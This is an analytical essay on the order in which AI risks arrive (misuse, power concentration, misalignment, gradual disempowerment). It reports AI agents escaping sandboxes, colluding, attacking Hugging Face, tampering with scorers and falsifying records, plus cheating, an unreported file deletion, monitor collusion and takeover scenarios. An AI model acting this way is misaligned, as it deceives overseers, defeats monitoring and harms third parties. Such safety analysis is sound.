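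While people do most of the research, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Once AI is good at every kind of research, the balance depends mostly on where people direct the computing power. The dangerous period is in between, when AI is superhuman at some kinds of research but not others, because it may then automate capabilities research much faster than safety research. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, six months would bring five years of progress in capabilities and only eighteen months in safety.

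Safety research could in principle pull ahead instead, but capabilities are easier to measure, and AI improves fastest where a computer can score its work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that the difficulty of evaluating work also slows capabilities research and much of the rest of the economy, which gives companies good reason to solve the problem. They might still solve it too late, after much of the time for alignment research has gone.

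Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Anthropic's models of early 2026 overselling unfinished work, playing down problems and sometimes cheating, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that a task was complete when it wasn't. Greenblatt, who wrote the paper, thinks this probably harms safety research only modestly more than capabilities research at present. The difference could grow, because companies will first fix the failures that lose them customers, which are mostly in work that is easier to check.

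One objection to the idea of a peak is that the later decline seems to require AI that is good at philosophy. Safety research involves questions that nobody can settle by experiment in time, such as which way of building a mind will remain safe when that mind is much more powerful. Training works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, and philosophy has few such answers. One critic gave only a 30 or 40 per cent chance that superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted.

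A defender of the peak can reply that reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test is a different skill from answering the deepest questions about what is valuable. Keeping AI aligned with its operators' intentions mainly requires the first skill, which a system that excels across many sciences would probably have. This reply is reasonable, but an obedient and brilliant AI could still help people make a terrible and permanent mistake about what to value.

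The risk from misalignment depends not only on the size of the safety tax but also on whether developers do enough safety work, and competition could stop them even after the tax starts to fall. If they do too little while the tax is at its highest, better methods may come too late. But if humanity gets past that peak, misalignment might be the largest risk for only the first part of the superhuman stage. Rulers would still not need human soldiers and officials, so the risk of power concentration could persist while the risk of misalignment declined.

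### Bounded misalignment

How dangerous the early part of that stage is depends on the kind of misalignment AI develops. Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that misalignment is still bounded, so failures stay related to the assigned task. If this remains true, people can use AI to monitor AI, because a model doing a task and a model told to monitor it would have no common agenda and so wouldn't collude.

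If four monitors each miss 30 per cent of cheats and make their mistakes independently, all four miss the same cheat less than 1 per cent of the time. If they collude, adding more monitors doesn't help. Bounded misalignment also means that a monitor needn't be weaker than the model it watches. Developers who fear scheming often prefer weak monitors because weak models are less likely to scheme, but a weak monitor may not understand what it sees.

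Barak thinks even bounded misalignment could do great damage in high-stakes work, including building better AI. If each generation helps to train the next, misalignment could be multiplied by some factor each time. With a factor of 0.8, it falls to about a tenth of its original level after ten generations, and with a factor of 1.2 it grows about sixfold. Barak finds it hard to believe that the factor will be exactly 1, and so expects misalignment to either grow or shrink. Barak is optimistic that companies can shrink it through investment and careful execution, without new discoveries, but accepts that this remains to be seen.

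Barak models misalignment as a single quantity and admits that this is a simplification. An AI system could become less likely to cheat while its worst cheating became more serious. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this is happening.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working on tasks from a cybersecurity test, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the others. They found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour using roughly 1,300 transcripts, most from a single week.

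The agents were trying to get a good score. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within hours they had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it noticed the cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, but those the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

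So far this fits Barak's description, because even a crime against another company was a means of passing a test. The agents' treatment of one another fits less well. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and that many helped others with no benefit to themselves. An agent that cared only about its own task would not do this. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also discussed an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

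The incident shows that separate copies can form a common purpose that nobody gave them. Barak's calculation holds only if copies fail independently, but in July hundreds of them failed together. The incident doesn't show that a monitor would collude with the model it is watching, since these agents all had similar tasks and goals.

It also weakens one premise of the argument for a peak, that an AI company would notice a parasite in its own systems. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after the week the investigators studied. The agents went unnoticed for weeks even though they made little effort to hide from people. A company will presumably monitor its systems more closely after such an incident, but later agents may also be better at hiding.

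Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with control of an AI company. In the earlier cheating, a single agent typically altered a test or opened a file of answers. Another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to do that by February 2027. The hidden group could then influence newer models while the company, and eventually the government and the army, came to depend on those models.

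"Halfway" is a judgement about motives and cooperation more than about power. These agents controlled no factories or weapons, and one reader pointed out that most ways of taking over the world wouldn't be available to AI within six months. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI, like the other companies with recent incidents of this kind, had removed safeguards to test the limits of its models. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* expresses more hope than a year earlier that people would identify and stop a misaligned AGI, although it cites the same kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that intelligence doesn't make AI good.

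The break-in partly fills a gap in the evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI games its instructions but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. In July, some of the agents joined the attack to get credentials and shared infrastructure, which is power-seeking on a small scale. They wanted them for a test score, and there is no sign that they had plans beyond the test.

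### Rarer cheating, worse cheating

Routine tests of newer models are more reassuring. Anthropic audits each generation of its models with scenarios in which a model could, for example, copy itself outside the company or cheat at a coding task. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointed out to Greenblatt that successive models have misbehaved less in these audits, though not steadily. Greenblatt accepted this as some evidence of progress but suspects that the models recognise most of the audits as tests.

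The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. Across 20 models, the rate ranges from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free some storage space. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

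OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and their models are among the most capable in the world, so capability alone doesn't lead to frequent cheating. The small differences among these seven mean little. If each of the 25 scenarios ran five times, as Faisal's description suggests, 0.8 per cent is a single run, and the 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is about five runs. The gap between these seven models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

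Harder tests give higher rates of cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every capability evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, lists rates of attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests from July 2026, ranging from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The next two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had rates of 11.4 and 12.6 per cent. With 475 attempts per model, the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, so there was no clear improvement.

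The institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply an intention to deceive and depends heavily on how a company trains its models. But the models didn't always disclose their cheating when researchers asked, and reading their reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

Task difficulty may explain much of the contrast with Gray Swan's results. Greenblatt finds that misalignment appears mostly when a task is at the limit of what a model can do, because a model that can easily do the task properly has little to gain from cheating. A fixed set of ordinary tasks gets easier with each new model, so the rate of cheating on them can fall even if new models would cheat as often as older ones on tasks near their limit. Automated AI research would consist largely of tasks near the models' limit.

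In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt says that misbehaviour has roughly become rarer but more serious since early 2025, with an unexpected spike in mid-2026. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer while the average case becomes a hundred times worse, expected harm still grows tenfold. Nobody has measured severity on such a scale, but the step from altering a test to attacking another company in a group of 700 is large. The falling rates are real progress, but they are probably better evidence of how useful the models are than of how likely a catastrophe is.

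### From cheating to takeover

Greenblatt doesn't think that present models have coherent goals of their own. They seem to have picked up a general habit of trying to look successful, including by cheating on tests, along with many narrower bad habits, because training rewarded work that looked good. Greenblatt still believes that these habits would lead to catastrophe if nobody fixed them.

The route starts when companies try to stop the cheating. A company penalises the cheating it catches, but the cheating it misses still earns a reward. Suppose a successful cheat gains one point and a detected cheat loses one. Cheating then raises the average score whenever people catch fewer than half the attempts. As AI takes on work that people can't easily check, people catch fewer attempts, and training may teach a model to cheat only where nobody will find out. If companies also train models on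 real projects lasting months, a model may score higher by hiding a failure for months. At some point the most reliable way to get a high score could be to control the people and machines that award it.

Patel objected in the interview that parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and most of the children grow up honest instead of becoming better thieves. Greenblatt replied that evolution gave children social instincts, and that AI undergoes far more training, with far more chances to learn exactly which cheats succeed. Patel answered that developers can test and correct a model in ways no parent can. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

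Patel also asked why an AI that wanted a high score wouldn't break into the company's servers, change the score and stop. It might do so, and the company would then protect its servers better and train models not to attack them. Greenblatt fears that this would select for AI that makes longer-term plans. An AI might also care about a real product, such as a better phone, and be willing to take over the world to make it.

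Many systems would probably have to act together, and Patel found it hard to believe that AI from different companies would do so. Greenblatt pointed out that models inherit traits from earlier models whose output they learn from. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced one model's tendency to express despair over its failures to such data, and the tendency persisted after they removed every visibly unhappy example. Fewer systems need to cooperate in another version of the scenario, where the AI that trains the next model secretly gives it harmful values.

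Finally, Patel argued that society would react long before a takeover, once AI had killed people or destroyed billions of dollars. Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible, but said that governments racing one another might accept a patch that hid the problem, especially if incidents were becoming rarer. By the end, Patel accepted that cheating could become extremely destructive but still didn't consider a takeover very likely.

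Misalignment doesn't have to develop in this way. Greenblatt sketches five simplified futures, with names that are half jokes:

| Future | What AI does | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Poor work that looks good, wherever checking is hard | The problem is visible but hard to fix |
| Hackistan | Frequent and increasingly elaborate cheating | They often find it afterwards but can't eliminate it |
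| Schemeria | Pursues long-term goals of its own | They repeatedly catch it in the act |
| Lurkville | Pursues such goals but waits for its chance | Nothing wrong |
| Easyland | What its developers intended | Nothing wrong |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt expected something like Hackistan. By April 2026, Slopolis seemed more likely around the time of full automation, although the July break-in looks much more like Hackistan. Greenblatt would worry more about Schemeria and Lurkville if models first gained hidden reasoning or a shared memory that people couldn't read. Either way, Greenblatt will worry about them once AI is far beyond human level.

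Slopolis contains no AI that wants power, but it could still lead to a takeover. If AI does most of the safety research and does it badly, the next generation may be more dangerous than anyone realises. Reliable AI that cared about doing the work well could instead make its successors safer, and they could do the same for theirs. Greenblatt considers this possible but doesn't think companies are clearly on course for it.

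Misalignment in 2026 is therefore at an early stage and mostly limited in scope. With the abilities AI systems have now, it can't lead directly to a takeover, but it could later if training extends it to larger goals or if it undermines the research meant to prevent worse misalignment.

A takeover might not require AI that is superhuman in every respect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt describes a "sudden robot coup" much like Cotra's scenario, in which American and Chinese military AI turns on both governments. Such a coup depends on how much of the army AI has replaced, so it is as much a risk of the transition as of the superhuman stage.

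### How likely a takeover has to be

Even a serious risk from misalignment might be smaller than the risk from people. The newsletter estimate of 23 per cent for control by fewer than 25 people, which assumes solved alignment, gives a useful comparison. Applying it to every future in which AI doesn't take over gives:

chance that a small group takes control = 23% × (1 − chance of AI takeover)

If the chance of an AI takeover is 35 to 40 per cent, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance that a small group takes control is 14 or 15 per cent, so misalignment is more than twice as large a risk. The two risks are equal when the chance of an AI takeover is about 19 per cent. The comparison overstates the relative risk of power concentration, because it assumes that superintelligence is certain to arrive, and because Greenblatt's estimate stops at 2040 while the estimate for power concentration runs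 to the end of the century. It treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

Opinions differ on whether the chance of a takeover is above or below 19 per cent. At the high end, *The Problem* argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. At the low end, the researcher David Dalrymple gave Transformer a range for existential risk from AI that starts at 5 per cent. If that figure and the 23 per cent for power concentration were both correct, misalignment would be the smaller risk, but anyone that optimistic about AI as a whole would probably reject the 23 per cent as well.

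Greenblatt concedes that the arguments for expecting an AI takeover are complicated and hard to judge, and that some may be wrong. The high estimates rest mainly on these arguments, because no experiment has yet tested a system more capable than the people supervising it. The claim that misalignment is the largest risk is strongest for the first years after AI automates AI research, when systems would be powerful and safety methods might lag behind. It is much weaker for later years, because nobody knows whether the safety tax will fall.

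## Other orders in which the risks could arrive

The three dangers may not arrive one after another or stay distinct, although the staged view assumes both. All three might become serious within a few months of each other, or an early shock such as mass unemployment might change which danger comes next. Misuse by people might become hard to tell apart from misbehaviour by AI. The worst outcome might also happen without a major attack, a coup or a disobedient AI.

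### Several dangers at one capability level

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and it can take ten mental steps for every one that anybody else takes. The country stands for millions of copies of an AI model running in a data centre. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

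1. The country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. If it follows instructions, terrorists might use some of its inhabitants to cause destruction on a much larger scale.
3. A dictator or a company that controlled the whole country might use it to dominate the world.
4. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
5. The speed of change might destabilise societies in other ways.

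Misalignment, misuse and power concentration all arise at the same capability level. They differ in whether the AI obeys and who can give it orders. If it doesn't obey, the danger is misalignment. If it does, the main danger is misuse when it obeys anyone who pays, and power concentration when it obeys only a few people. A more capable AI could lead to any of these situations.

Amodei discusses each risk as if the others were solved. The discussion of mass destruction, for example, assumes that the AI will not go rogue. This structure organises the essay and does not predict which danger comes first. Amodei does say that people should probably worry substantially more about seizures of power than about destruction by individuals and small groups.

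Misuse, however, becomes dangerous before AI amounts to a country of geniuses, even if all three dangers are present later. *The Adolescence of Technology* points out that people able to release a plague rarely want to, because the ability takes years of disciplined study and usually comes with a career to lose. AI that guided an average person through the work would make that ability available to people who do want to use it. In January 2026, Amodei thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology to make a biological weapon. Giving that help requires much less ability than a country of geniuses would have.

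By June 2026, Amodei was writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that serious risks from cyberattack had arrived, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. This sequence still puts misuse before misalignment, but only by a little. Power concentration has no fixed place in it. Amodei thinks rapid progress could allow a "surprise seizure of power" by any of several dangerous actors.

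Faster progress would shorten the gaps further. Suppose that, at the recent pace, AI would become dangerous in biology two years before it could escape human control. If AI research sped up tenfold, the gap would shrink to about ten weeks.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could reverse the order if it happened inside one company with little public notice. Terrorists and other outsiders couldn't misuse the new models until they were released or stolen. Until then, the company's leaders would have exclusive access to models that might be misaligned, so power concentration and misalignment would become serious together.

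Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei considers only a modest gain in capability and implicitly treats progress as mostly stopping there. This does limit the thought experiment, which shows that three dangers can exist at one level of capability but not how the balance between them changes at higher levels. The thought experiment therefore doesn't count against the claim about superhuman AI, but it does weaken the idea that each danger has a separate period. Misuse probably becomes possible first, but the time in which it is the only serious danger could be very short.

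### How early changes affect later ones

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks which large change AI will bring first, because early changes affect who has power, what people believe about AI and what tools they have when the next change comes. It compares three hypothetical paths. In the third path, "epistemics" means how people find things out and decide what to believe.

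| Path | What happens first | The world when AGI arrives | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence | Much like the present | Prepare to automate safety research; prepare for a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up business and research, though research still needs people | Richer, with many people out of work and governments struggling to keep up | Write rules for AI agents; keep power balanced among people |
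| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Much better informed, if the tools are trustworthy | Measure which tools deserve trust; lay the groundwork for large-scale coordination |

Whether a project is worth doing now can depend on the path. On the silent path, Forethought would leave most other preparations until superintelligent AI can help with them. Waiting that long on the turbocharged path would mean ignoring years of upheaval. The newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, recommends contingency plans in case governments fall behind private groups or stop acting in their citizens' interest. It adds that plans requiring strong political will may become more realistic, because AI will be a much bigger political issue.

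Forethought doesn't rank misuse, power concentration and misalignment on each path, but the turbocharged economy fits the staged view best. On that path, AI replaces workers for years before superintelligence arrives, which gives rulers time to become less dependent on other people. The silent path has almost no such middle stage. On the epistemics path, good tools could help the public notice preparations for a coup, while bad ones could help a ruler control what people believe long before AI replaced the army. The staged view is therefore partly a forecast that something like the turbocharged economy will come first.

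Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves as much attention as it gets. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and AI systems in late 2025 already seemed close to causing important changes. About a billion people were using chatbots every week, three years after ChatGPT came out. The events of 2026 make a completely silent intelligence explosion even harder to imagine, although a company could still hide the decisive step. But Forethought gives no probabilities, and it expects different changes to happen at the same time, so an economic boom could overlap with a secret intelligence explosion.

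People may also have some choice over the order. Forethought suggests developing some technologies, such as tools that help people coordinate, faster than others so that society has them before superintelligence. If that worked, the order of the risks would depend on what people invested in as well as on what AI could do.

In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond makes the stronger claim that if humanity handles superintelligence badly, it will probably be because it failed to adapt to weaker AI. He argues that AI only has to be better than every human expert for people to copy it into billions of artificial workers. He expects the resulting upheaval to be well under way before anyone develops superintelligence, and to overwhelm the institutions that people will need to manage every other risk from AI.

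Hammond relies on the Solow model, a standard model of economic growth in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Hammond recognises that capital, such as machines, buildings and power stations, will limit growth. This could slow the upheaval a lot. In a common version of the model, where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling labour alone raises output by only about 59 per cent. Billions of artificial workers would still have to wait for factories and electricity, so Hammond's image of 5,000 years of economic history passing in a couple of months seems too fast.

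Artificial workers could also do AI research in data centres that already exist. Superintelligence might then arrive before most of the economy had changed, which is the opposite of Hammond's order.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because institutional failure makes later dangers harder to manage whenever it happens. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that institutions fail during the transition, and that the chance of an AI takeover is 30 per cent if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if institutions were certain to hold. Nearly half of the takeover risk would come from the earlier failure, but anyone sorting catastrophes by their final cause would put all of it under misalignment.

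### Misuse of agents and misaligned agents

Richard Ngo, who did the research behind the argument at OpenAI, questions whether misuse and misalignment are separate categories. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo says that people misuse a tool by directing it themselves, but misuse an agent by giving it a goal and letting it work. An AI that had chosen the same goal for itself would then do much the same things, which might include raising money, breaking into computers and hiding its tracks.

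Many of the technical defences are similar too. A company can use many of the same monitoring tools to catch dangerous users and dangerous behaviour by the AI itself. A backdoored model and a model that is hiding its goals both behave normally until a particular input makes them act very differently, so detecting them is a similar problem. Ngo also compares jailbreaking, in which a person writes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, with a secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave.

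Ngo thinks the size of a threat matters more for governments than whether a person or an AI started it. Publishing a powerful model looks dangerous if terrorists are likely to make a biological weapon, but it may help if the likely maker is a state, because the state will have AI anyway and other people need it for defence. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one remote server is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

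Ngo would replace the two categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to take power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. Either the AI or the people may be in charge, and possibly nobody knows which. The term covers both the small coalitions that are a reason to worry about spreading AI too widely and the large ones that are a reason to worry about concentrating it.

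This describes some cases well, such as a coup in which the plotters' AI systems only pretend to be loyal. Soldiers defending a parliament wouldn't need to know whether the plotters or the AI systems were really in command. But prevention still depends on where the goal came from. Better training might remove a harmful goal from an AI but can't remove one from a dictator, and the threat of prison, which may deter a person, may have no effect on an AI.

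Monitoring also works differently for misuse and misalignment. If a criminal misuses one copy of a model, another copy can check it, because the second doesn't share the criminal's goal. Copies that shared a hidden goal might collude instead. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed attempts by a model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Barak accepted that such things happen but said collusion wasn't widespread.

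Ngo's argument therefore applies better to stopping an attack in progress than to preventing one. It also means the staged view might instead have to predict that the most dangerous coalitions grow from small groups into companies and states, while control within them passes from people to AI. That shift in control might have no clear date, even for the people involved.

### What happens if alignment succeeds

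Misuse and misalignment are also connected because solving one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung discuss an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. They count seizures of power as misuse. Some philosophers argue that the second risk follows from the meaning of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want.

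Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that argument is hasty. If an AI were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough for a dictator to rely on through a long plot.

The risks also depend on whether an AI's alignment is static, meaning its goals match its owner's now, or dynamic, meaning its goals change along with the owner's. Dynamic alignment does more to prevent an AI takeover, but it also makes the AI more useful for a human takeover, which might take many steps and several changes of plan. The worst case is a partly aligned AI that is obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still likely to seize power later.

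Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung believe some influential alignment methods increase the risk of misuse in practice. One common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more helpful to an attacker. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and developers can remove them with further training. A government could also force a company to use the same methods to make a model serve the government. Even corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI's goals, lets a new owner give the AI worse goals.

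Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this conclusion speculative, and they looked at only a few methods. But if better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely and a human takeover more likely, the ranking of the risks depends on both how capable AI is and which problems people have solved.

The conflict is avoidable. Less competition between developers, independent risk assessments before release and clearer legal liability could reduce both dangers. Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, could also reduce both. It might prevent many kinds of misuse without giving anybody a new way to control the model.

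The claim that misalignment is the largest risk from superhuman AI holds if people build such AI before they can reliably align it. If they can align it first, who controls it becomes more important.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future even if every AI does as it is told and nobody plots to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work. This need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy.

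The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI that is cheaper, easier to copy and less regulated. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to those that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they also stop investing in the skills for it, which speeds up the replacement.
2. Workers earn less. Unless governments redistribute income, people can buy less, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
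3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which, as Hadshar also argues, gives them less reason to look after citizens. Some states that live on oil have gone the same way.
4. AI produces and spreads more of the culture. A belief that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but it could now survive if AI systems kept spreading it.
5. Each change makes the others harder to resist. AI companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it, and it gains power over them.

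This could feel like prosperity at first, because people might grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

None of the three risks covers this outcome, because it can happen without an attacker or a ruling clique, and each AI may do exactly what its developers intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It would be a structural risk in DeepMind's scheme. It could be the main danger in the same period as power concentration, because both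 depend on AI replacing people. It could also lead to power concentration, since a public that nobody needs is easier for a small group to rule.

Voters might resist while the government still needs their work. In the same LessWrong discussion, Barak conceded that democratic leaders sometimes defy public opinion, but he thought this was much harder when people feel the effects in their daily lives, as they do with petrol prices. The fifth step, however, would weaken voters' position by making them dependent on the government.

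*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption behind such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted because impoverished customers would buy less from the companies that fund AI, and angry voters could block new data centres. If it stalled halfway, people would have lost some influence but might be able to recover it. Each step Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but it is much less certain that the process would continue until the loss was permanent. They call the risk substantial without giving a probability.

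### A combination of smaller failures

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, no single cause will be to blame. Several problems, each too small to be a catastrophe, could combine to cause one. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

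*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a single AI whose failures are inconsistent and don't serve any goal, whereas Barak uses it to describe how a society fails. The paper found that models' failures became more inconsistent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting.

In Barak's example, many people lose their jobs and blame AI, so public opinion turns against it and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the public release of new models, so only AI companies and security agencies can use them. Rumours spread about what these models can do, partly because in one or two cases a misaligned model has acted in the outside world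 without permission. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually, one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to attack first.

All three risks play a part in this story, but none of them alone causes the disaster, which is a war between states. The terrorist attack is misuse, the restricted models concentrate power, and the models that act without permission are misaligned. The government's reaction to misuse arguably does more damage than the attack, because it starts the secrecy and the race. Some elements of the story already existed by late 2026, when OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and developers were holding back some models to prevent misuse.

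Any particular chain of events like this is unlikely, but less so if each event makes the next more probable. If four independent events each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that all four happen is about 0.8 per cent. If the first has a 30 per cent chance but each of the others has a 60 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is about 6.5 per cent. Many chains could also end in disaster, so their combined probability could be much larger than that of any one of them.

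Barak's guess is still hard to test, because "hot mess" includes every combination of causes and so fits more outcomes than a narrower category would. Barak gives no number for it and thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. Even so, estimates that consider one risk at a time will miss disasters of this kind, since experts in terrorism might rightly call Barak's attack survivable and experts in unemployment might say the same of the job losses.

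If combinations made up half of the total danger, the shares of misuse, power concentration and misalignment would each be halved, and their order would stay the same. But that order would be a poorer guide to prevention, because preventing any essential step can stop the whole chain of events. In Barak's example, better support for people who lost their jobs might prevent a war between the United States and China.

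## When to work on each risk

Much of the protection against AI risks takes years to develop, so work on a danger that is years away may have to start now. Similarly, support for people who lose their jobs works best if governments set it up before the layoffs begin. Working on the risks in the order they appear in the staged view would be a mistake if the later dangers need the slowest work.

### The latest useful start

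The lead time of a piece of work is how long it takes to give protection. To be ready when the danger arrives, the work has to begin by this date:

latest useful start = date of the danger − lead time

In the invented example, the transition starts in year 4 and superhuman AI arrives in year 6. Suppose laws on who may command the government's and the army's AI take three years to draft, pass and put into force, and alignment research takes five years to produce methods that work on superhuman systems.

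| Danger | Begins | Protection | Lead time | Latest useful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Year 4 | Laws on who commands AI | 3 years | Year 1 |
| Misalignment | Year 6 | Alignment research | 5 years | Year 1 |

Work on both the laws and alignment research has to start by year 1, although misuse then accounts for 77 per cent of expected catastrophes. A government that always worked on the largest current risk would start on the laws in year 4 and have them in year 7, a year after the transition ended. It would start alignment research in year 6 and get results in year 11, just as the superhuman stage in the example ends.

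Late work still has some value because these dangers last for years, but delay can add a lot of risk. If alignment research starts in year 3 instead of year 1, people spend the first two years of the superhuman stage without its results. At the example's hazard rates, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe in those two years is about 5 per cent, while the chance of a misuse catastrophe in all four years of stage A is about 2 per cent. Even if the research would only have halved the misalignment hazard, the delay adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk, which is more than the total misuse risk in stage A.

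Misuse remains just as urgent. If it is already dangerous, a vaccine factory that takes three years to build should have been started three years ago, and each further month of delay postpones its completion. Work on all three risks therefore has to overlap if lead times are similar to these. The work can be funded at different levels, since a few lawyers can draft a law but a vaccine factory needs a large budget from the start.

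### If superhuman AI comes early

Now suppose superhuman AI may arrive in year 3. Five years of alignment research that begins at once will then finish two years too late. People can still choose projects that pay off sooner, even if these achieve less, or try to delay the danger.

The possibility that a risk arrives early can deserve a lot of attention even if it is unlikely. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, it is better to do work early and to work on risks that might come early. This is because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. The paper applies this to AI and suggests that people may be doing too little to prepare for AI coming soon, because there will be no time to deal with that case later.

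To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that superhuman AI arrives in year 3 and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives in year 6. Because the field is growing, researchers will have done 300 person-years of work by year 3 and 2,000 by year 6. If the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the work already done, a person-year that helps only in the early case is worth 0.2 ÷ 300, and one that helps only in the late case is worth 0.8 ÷ 2,000. The first is worth about 1.7 times as much as the second, although the early case is only a quarter as likely.

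By late 2026, some forecasters thought the early case was the likely one. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. Jurkovic also thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results by then, and wants them to lobby the AI companies and the state of California instead, turning to Congress or the White House if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

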